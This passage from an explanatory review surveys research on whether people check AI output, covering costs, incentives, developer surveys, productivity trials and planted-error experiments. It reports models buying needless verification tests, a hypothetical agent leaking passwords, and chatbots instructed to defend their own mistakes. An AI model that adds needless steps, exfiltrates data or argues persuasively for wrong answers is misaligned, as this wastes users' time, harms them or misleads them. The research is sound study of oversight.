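Holstein and colleagues tried such bonuses on 180 people who were classifying distorted photographs. A flat bonus cut the share of AI answers that people accepted outright from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many participants chose to solve a picture themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. When the bonus applied only to pictures on which the AI had low confidence, accuracy rose to 65.3%. On pictures that people classify better than the AI does, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The bonus helped when it directed people's effort to the low-confidence pictures, but not when it merely reduced their reliance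 on the AI.

An employer who can't see whether people check might instead pay them for correct results. If the developer's 10-minute check is perfect, the reward would have to be worth at least 10/(1 − *p*) minutes, where *p* is the probability that the model is right. The minimum is 200 minutes when the model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 at 99% and 10,000 at 99.9%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

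One proposal is to plant known errors in a fixed share of tasks and pay people a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus worth 200 minutes of a person's time makes a 10-minute check worthwhile however accurate the model is. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real errors, or people may learn to spot the planted ones and ignore the rest.

This proof extends earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Wharton's summary of that work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people then know where to check.

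### Do models check when it pays?

Coding agents often decide when to run a test or inspect another agent's work. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on decisions like these. In each of 324 scenarios, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test or take over. The scenarios state the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios, or 97%. The other models did so in 57% to 82%.

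The models' most common mistake in deciding whether to verify was checking too much. In 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began. Testing was worth the fee in 42 of them. In the other 32, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Together, the models bought 108 needless tests, and 61 of those would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Some models also skipped tests that were worth the fee, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of 42.

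In seven pairs of matching scenarios, Sonnet bought an audit every time that was the best choice. In the other version of each pair, it could have learned the same thing by giving the work to one partner and watching the result, but it never did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna still made mistakes when Chu and Huang gave it the exact probabilities that the evidence implied. It corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones.

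Lijo's experiment is closer to the developer's situation. A Claude model reviewed short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure, and could look up the nine relevant lines in the companies' filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs were wrong. The reviewer's choices closely followed this calculation. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or more, it checked every line.

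The model followed the arithmetic just as closely when it was given a false error rate. Lijo told it that 3% of the briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30%. It then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. This test used one model with its costs written into the prompt, but many automated review systems could fail in the same way if someone gives them an optimistic error rate.

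The timing of checks matters too. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 76.6% of its tasks when it checked only the final phase of its work, which made up 4% of its steps. When it checked every fifth step, it ran about five times as many checks and solved 75.0%. The difference is small, but the extra checks did not help.

### Unknown accuracy

The formulas assume *p* is known, but the developer has to estimate it, and an imperfect check misleads her. If 20 outputs in 100 are wrong and she catches 14, she will think the model is right 86% of the time. If she stops checking, she learns more about its accuracy only from mistakes she happens to discover later.

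Showing that a model is good enough to accept unchecked takes a lot of checking. By Lijo's rule, the number of outputs she must check without finding an error is about three divided by the highest error rate she can tolerate. In the 500-minute example that rate is 2.3%, so she needs about 130 correct outputs in a row to be 95% confident, which would take about 22 hours to check. The result holds only for that kind of task. A model's stated confidence might give a quicker estimate if it is calibrated.

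The detection rate may also change with *p*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so a check that works well on a poor model may work badly on a good one. If *d* fell to 0.4 for the model that is right 95% of the time, the benefit of checking would drop from 22 minutes to 8.8, less than the check takes. Higher volume can also outweigh better accuracy. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

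### Errors that cluster

A model can have a high average accuracy and still do badly on a few tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a model gets 90 easy ones all right and 2 of the other 10 wrong. It is right 98% of the time, so if the developer can't tell the two groups apart, the fastest policy is to accept everything, which averages 12 minutes per task and lets both errors through. If she can recognise the ten hard tasks, she checks only those, catches both errors and averages 4.2 minutes per task.

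*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies users who know a model's average quality but not where it is weak. Gans treats the model's knowledge as points scattered along a line of possible questions, with worse answers in the gaps between them. Long gaps contain more questions, so users land in them more often. If gaps of 2 and 8 units alternate, the average gap is 5 units, but the average question falls in a gap of 6.8. When the points are scattered at random, the average question falls in a gap twice the average length. Adding knowledge shrinks all the gaps without changing that ratio. A better model is therefore still uneven, and a user who can see the gaps benefits even from a model she would be wrong to trust blindly.

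*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI can make more work look verified while more errors get through, because models tend to make the same errors.

### Learning lost by not doing the task

Spending an hour on a task by hand may make later tasks quicker. If it saves *v* minutes on them, the net time spent is *s* − *v*, and with a perfect check the model must be right more than (*a* + *c*)/(*s* − *v*) of the time. When *v* is 15 minutes, this threshold rises from 20% to 27%. For a beginner who would save 50 minutes later, it exceeds 100%, so no model is accurate enough.

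In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. AI help impaired their understanding, code reading and debugging, and did not save significant time on average. Anthropic reports that developers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier. A developer needs those skills to check AI output, so relying on AI now could lower *d* and raise *c* later.

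The effect varied in size and even direction across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in total in which AI help harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains went mainly to people who had asked it to explain concepts.

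Checking an AI's verdict may preserve some of the learning that copying it would lose. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) considers people who judge whether evidence supports a claim and then read a correct explanation. The theory assumes that a genuine attempt to check the evidence teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, and that copying the AI's verdict teaches very little. So people can end up less able to judge claims alone if they believe their assistant is always right than if they know it makes mistakes, because knowing this leads them to check. Trattner has explored this only in simulations, and expects it to hold least well for novices, who often learn a lot from studying worked examples.

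## How do developers check AI output, and what does it cost them?

The cost model assumes that developers know how long a check takes and how much it catches, but few have these numbers. Researchers know how developers actually check AI output mostly from surveys, in which people describe their own habits, and from a few studies that recorded programmers at work.

### What developers say they check

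*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. To review an agent's code, 63% compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the diff (a listing of the lines that changed) and 53% try to understand the approach behind it. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

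So these developers check mainly by reading. That can work well if the reader knows what the code should do. Someone who has the shop's discount rule in front of her can see that the code gives the discount at exactly 100 euros. Without such a rule, she has to judge whether the code looks right, and 51% of the respondents find it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Large changes or changes to many files are a struggle to review for 55%, and 69% agree that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents write.

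Scientists who write their own programs check less formally. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 written accounts in July and August 2025, mostly from US universities. Each scientist described one task, how she had used AI for it and how she had decided that the result was acceptable. The 506 accounts with enough detail to classify mention these checks, often more than one at a time:

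| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain its code | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

How much a developer learns from running the code depends on what they check. One scientist ran it on two small data files she had made, for which she could easily work out the right answer. Others stopped as soon as they saw no error message. Of the 88 people who had asked AI for help with debugging, 31 mentioned only running the code. If they looked only for the old error, they would have accepted Claude's repair of Vendetect, which stopped the crash but broke the tool.

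The figure for automated tests probably understates how often scientists use them. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the writer clearly meant a test suite, and people leave things out when they answer open questions. Wu and colleagues gave respondents a list of options, which partly explains their much higher figure. Still, 29% of the scientists said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests, about ten times as many as mentioned automated tests for the AI-written code.

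O'Brien and colleagues also asked the scientists how confident they were in their own evaluation of the output. Their confidence was not reliably related to which checks they described or how many. It rose with their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). A scientist who checks until she feels sure may therefore stop early because she trusts the tool. Experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations than beginners, but reported much the same checks.

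Some of them knew they were cutting corners. One wrote that as the work became longer and more complicated, she read less and resorted more to "just running the code and seeing what happens".

### Reading the Sonar figures

Sonar (2026), which sells code-checking tools, reported in January 2026 that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI code to work correctly, yet only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar called this a "verification gap".

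Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) includes the survey questions, which make the gap between distrust and checking look less dramatic. In October 2025, 1,149 developers rated statements on a five-point scale, and Sonar counted only those who chose "completely agree". 4% completely agreed that they trust AI code to be correct, so the other 96% include everyone who agreed somewhat. Similarly, the 52% who do not "always" check include people who nearly always do. Counting only the top answer makes distrust look common and checking look rare.

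Developers can also sensibly leave some lines unchecked, since a test run is of little use after accepting a one-word completion. But the survey indicates that many developers commit some AI code unchecked although they know it can be wrong. The effort of review may explain why: 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, while 27% said it takes less.

These percentages don't show what developers count as checking or what makes them stop. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to find out, but the study has no findings yet. The researchers have 163 survey responses from Finland and intend to interview 20 to 50 professionals. In some interviews they will ask "why" repeatedly, so that a developer who avoids using AI to review AI code has to explain what she thinks she would lose. They also want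 to know how much care people consider enough when a deadline is close.

### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent often stops to ask permission, for example to run a command or open a file. The developer then has to judge an action before it happens, and the diff may never show its effects. An agent could read a file of passwords, send them to an outside server, and still deliver perfect code.

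Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Of the 105 developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

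Some of these approvals are surely harmless. A developer who has seen the same command a hundred times has little reason to study it again, and the survey did not ask whether any approval had led to damage. But developers don't seem to review more closely when the risks are greater. For six of the seven types, developers of safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did. Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approve something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

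Perhaps these developers watch the agent instead of studying each request. Most respondents (57%) follow the agent's output and step in when needed, and Wu and colleagues cite usage records from Anthropic in which experienced users of its coding agent approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often. A developer who is watching can stop and reverse a wrong edit, but can't take back passwords that have already left the machine.

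Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four types of action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues think diffs help because they give people something concrete to look at, and they propose that agents show in advance what an action will change. They also recommend that teams keep a log of agents' actions and review it with the code, which only 20% of respondents do. Neither previews nor logs would make a mistake reversible, so they also suggest checkpoints that developers can return to. One respondent would give agents broad freedom if it were hard for them to cause "a large, silent failure".

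### Speeding up and exploring

How much checking a suggestion needs depends on what the programmer knew before she saw it. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people work with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, and distinguished two modes of use. In *acceleration* mode, the programmer knows what to write next and wants to write it faster. She glances at a suggestion and accepts it if it matches what she had in mind. In *exploration* mode, she doesn't know how to proceed. She describes what she wants, compares several suggestions and checks her choice more thoroughly.

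Barke and colleagues illustrate exploration with a programmer who knows Python but has never used the plotting library matplotlib. She asks for a histogram, reads three of the suggestions, copies part of one, runs it and looks at the chart.

A programmer who tries an unfamiliar function suggested by an AI is like someone following a lead. She learns from the suggestion that `plt.hist` may be worth trying, then looks at the chart to see whether the function does what she wants. In acceleration mode, she already has a plan and compares the suggestion with it rather than looking for information. Even a glance can then be a reasonable check, provided that her plan is right and she notices small departures from it, such as `>=` where she meant `>`.

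An exploring programmer can't check a suggestion at a glance, because she lacks the knowledge to judge it that way. In the matplotlib example, the programmer trusts the suggestions more because the first three look alike, but their similarity is weak evidence because all three come from the same model. Running the code is a better check.

Programmers can accept a suggestion without believing it is correct. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label what they had been doing in each short segment, 3,137 segments in total. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it, but planning to do so later. A programmer might do this because the editor shows suggestions in a single colour and highlights the code properly only after she accepts it. She might also accept several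 lines one by one and then judge them together. Code accepted this way is treated as a lead, provided the programmer comes back to check it.

A company that logs only acceptances misses this later work. Using the labels nearly doubled Mozannar and colleagues' estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with Copilot. Wu and colleagues, citing the same study, put the time spent verifying suggestions at about a fifth of the total. That figure is for Copilot as of August 2022, and developers who now review an agent's changes to twenty files are doing a different task.

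### A trial that timed the work

Spending a fifth of one's time checking AI suggestions is worthwhile if they save more time than that. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested whether AI saved time overall for 16 experienced developers. The developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported the time they spent on each, including changes that reviewers asked for. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

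Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts also expected a reduction: economists predicted 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Checking accounts for part of the extra time. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and found that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output on the 44 recorded tasks where AI was allowed. That is roughly 11 of the 119 minutes. Without that work, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, longer than by hand. The 9% leaves out some checking, because time spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked was counted in a separate category for testing and debugging.

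Bad suggestions also waste the time developers spend requesting, reading and repairing them. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's outputs. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

The cost model suggests another reason for the slowdown. These developers knew their projects so well that they could do a task by hand quickly, while reading unfamiliar code still took time. The trial offers moderate evidence for this, since AI slowed developers down more on kinds of task they already knew well. Some found AI very helpful in areas where they were beginners. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, estimated that AI had saved three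 hours.

Becker and colleagues do not conclude that AI slows down most developers. Their participants worked on old, complicated projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards and many unwritten conventions that the models had no access to. The models were also far weaker than current ones. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is likely to persist with newer models, because anyone who judges by feel whether AI is saving them time can make the same mistake.

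### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the raw results in February 2026. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

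METR calls these data an unreliable signal, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Across all ten, it would save 20%. If she keeps the two tasks with 80% savings out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

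Other problems made the measurements less certain. METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the gain from AI. It also thinks developers probably gained more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

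In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the results and estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the participants had some idea of where AI would help, even though the first group had badly misjudged how much it would.

### Newer measurements

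Later estimates of the gain are much larger, but none comes from timing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nonessential dashboard. METR warns that participants in its first trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed.

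Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead estimated productivity from code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents must have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, which depends heavily on that assumption. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, though the difference may be due to chance, and they still took longer to finish. Kwa adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

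AI seems to save developers the least time on reviewing. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned developers twice, and the second time 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the study's six tasks for which the average answer did not show a time saving. Some participants had become less cautious between the two rounds, and one recalled doing "a lot more fact checking" half a year earlier. Another was spending more time checking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

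Wu and colleagues similarly found that agents had reduced the workload of 83% of their respondents, but that 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 38% work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task itself.

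In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers described how they had lost time with agents. Of the 67 usable answers, 49% mentioned wrong, plausible-but-wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned verification. Engineers who complained of bad output still reported saving as many hours as everyone else, a median of nine in the past week. But the question about hours covered only the engineers' own tools, not the time they spent on AI-generated material from colleagues.

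That omission could be large. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites May 2026 data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. According to the paper, the data showed lasting gains for individuals, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster than those gains. Such data can't establish that AI caused the increases, but they are consistent with one person saving time by passing unchecked work to another.

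Studies also disagree because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, and found that a typical study uses five. They conclude that assistants can support productivity, but the evidence does not yet justify a simple answer for all settings. To learn how much time checking takes, a team would have to time its own work, including the hours reviewers spend on other people's AI code.

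## Do people who check catch the errors?

A team that timed its reviews would learn how long checking takes, but not how many errors its reviewers miss, because nobody records an unnoticed error. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know in advance which outputs are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot's summary of a science article contained small planted mistakes. For example, the summary said that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article said particulates. Participants who repeated a mistake in their own summaries had missed it.

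How many errors people catch depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with 78% of a model's wrong answers and only 67% of its right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, where the false answer tends to sound better. So a detection rate from one experiment is a poor guide to the rate for another set of errors, and comparisons between groups within an experiment are more informative.

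One of those groups should see no AI output, because someone who gives a wrong answer after reading a wrong suggestion might have got the question wrong anyway.

### With and without the model's suggestions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions where GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, had reported low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and others saw only the question. On the 46 test questions that the model got right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy was 19.3% without the suggestions and 24.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

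Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The model counted as wrong when its most common answer in 20 attempts was wrong, so even then one of the two suggestions on the screen was sometimes right.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. On average, the suggestions did no measurable harm, since people without them also got four out of five of these questions wrong. But they did harm on some questions. On 15 questions with two wrong suggestions, most people who didn't see the suggestions answered correctly, but most who saw them did not. On 18 other questions with two wrong suggestions, most people who saw them still answered correctly.

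### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers in an experiment with 162 members of the public. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

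Overall accuracy was similar: 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation. But people accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers respectively, and these figures reveal a large difference in detection. Accepting a right answer adds equally to accuracy and to acceptance, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If *d* is the detection rate, what remains is

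accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*).

Solving for *d* gives approximate detection rates:

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 98% | 41% |

When shown explanations, people accepted nearly every answer. Their overall accuracy stayed high because they accepted most of the right answers, which made up for the errors they missed. About 79% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 70% if they had accepted every answer. When shown passages, 91% of the answers they accepted were right.

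The explanation group could not open the article, so they were judging one AI's output by another's. The researchers also told them that a different AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct, but had prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. Explanations that set out the evidence on both sides might do less harm, but the experiment is a fair test of the many products that write explanations defending an answer.

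People who saw passages rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a list or a summary. For those longer answers, accuracy was highest with the full article, though the difference from passages was not statistically significant.

### Planted defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a coding agent. Their 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible automated check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

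Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the check had missed, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. If 80% of a model's answers are correct, and a reviewer rejects 39% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, 87% of the answers she accepts are correct.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work beyond the required test, but often their checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily show this. Testing one charge with an equal refund would show it, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases, participants only reran an example, asked the agent to "check" its work or did something equally general. In 35, they produced evidence that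 revealed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't notice the defect.

Programmers who read code without running it did no better in an experiment by Kaufman and Murali (2026), reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with assertions written by older OpenAI models, and asked whether each assertion described the function correctly. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

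The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, each listed once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the faulty assertion gives [1, 1] as the expected result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Even accurate comments explaining the assertions did not help. People who read comments that left out part of what the assertion required were less accurate than people who read accurate comments, and more confident than people who had no comment.

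### Do assistants make code less secure?

Security flaws are a good test of whether people check AI-written code, because an insecure program usually runs normally. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Other early experiments had different results. In one with 58 students, the assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%, and in another with 25 participants, it improved security on the harder problems.

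In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers, hired through a freelancing site. Each developer did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different one without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission, through Google, to read a mailbox. The developers knew the researchers would assess security.

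None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and Copilot made no significant difference to security. It did help people finish. On the mailbox task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. The study therefore did not replicate Perry and colleagues' finding that assistants make code less secure, but people can now put flawed programs into use that they would not have finished by hand.

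Few developers noticed the flaws. They described their own solution as insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without, which is not a statistically significant difference. Only two deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. One of them asked it to review the code and received relevant advice, but finished without acting on it.

Afterwards, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the saved sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption standards, but it added the missing check that a certificate belongs to the intended server in only 42% of cases. It never mentioned several of the flaws in the mailbox programs. GPT-4o is now an old model and a current one might find more, but someone would still have to ask it to improve the code.

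### Why errors get past people

A plausible answer makes people less likely to keep checking. Xu and colleagues noticed that participants tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten more developers to think aloud, those who used a counterexample were mostly confirming a suspicion they already had. If an assertion looked right, they had less reason to search for an input that would break it. In the main experiment, people who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97.

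Doubting an answer does not always stop people from accepting an error. In Liu and colleagues' study of 77 people, some participants paused over an answer, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted the error, though the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found no evidence that people who questioned an older model about its answers ended up more accurate than the model alone.

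Attention also seems to fade when the output keeps being right. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they examined an AI's work at first, then decided "I can offload this" once it was doing well. In their experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs a larger trial. Averaged over all the tasks, participants caught about as many hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure as after.

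In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that students who accepted more code-completion suggestions did worse on questions testing whether they were paying attention, while those who looked at suggestions for longer did better. The students may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that quick acceptance causes inattention.

Sometimes the reader doesn't know enough to see the error. None of the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study wrote code to confirm that the server's certificate matched the server's name. A person who has never heard of that step will not notice that it is missing, however long she spends checking the code.

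The evidence that general programming skill helps is less consistent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no difference. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

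### Changing how people check

One way to prevent anchoring is to have people answer before they see the output. This is an example of what designers call a *cognitive forcing function*, an interruption that makes someone think before proceeding. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that committing to a judgment first, or having to wait for the AI's advice, reduces overreliance more dependably than explanations do. But it cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such interventions failed. Forcing functions can also make people reject more correct outputs, and in one experiment participants did best with the designs they liked least.

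Liu and colleagues' results fit the idea that thinking first helps people catch errors. People who missed few of the planted errors tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot, and several said they already had an outline in mind. Perhaps careful people are just more likely both to read the task first and to catch errors. Still, a programmer who first works out the balance after a refund, as in the earlier example of the 100-euro order, has a test for the billing defect.

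The right question can help even after people have seen the AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both questions was no improvement, so extra review questions may just add work.

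Making people distrust AI does not have the same effect. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 125 students and professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When they learned that a language model had written the fix they first chose, some switched to the human-written one regardless of technical merit, without finding anything wrong with the code they rejected.

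Making a real check easier has better support. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task and the reward for getting it right, much as the developer does in the cost model above. They tested this in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but made no difference in easy ones. Simpler explanations and higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance further.

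This result is compatible with that of Irons and colleagues, whose explanations were also quick to read, because a person can compare an explanation of a maze with the maze in front of her. Irons and colleagues' explanations helped people reach a verdict faster but didn't make it easier to compare the answer with the article. The passages did make that comparison easier, and people using them were faster than with the full article and at least as good at catching errors. For code, a tool could similarly show an input and the result the program gives for it. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who judged AI code with the help of such test cases reported less mental effort.

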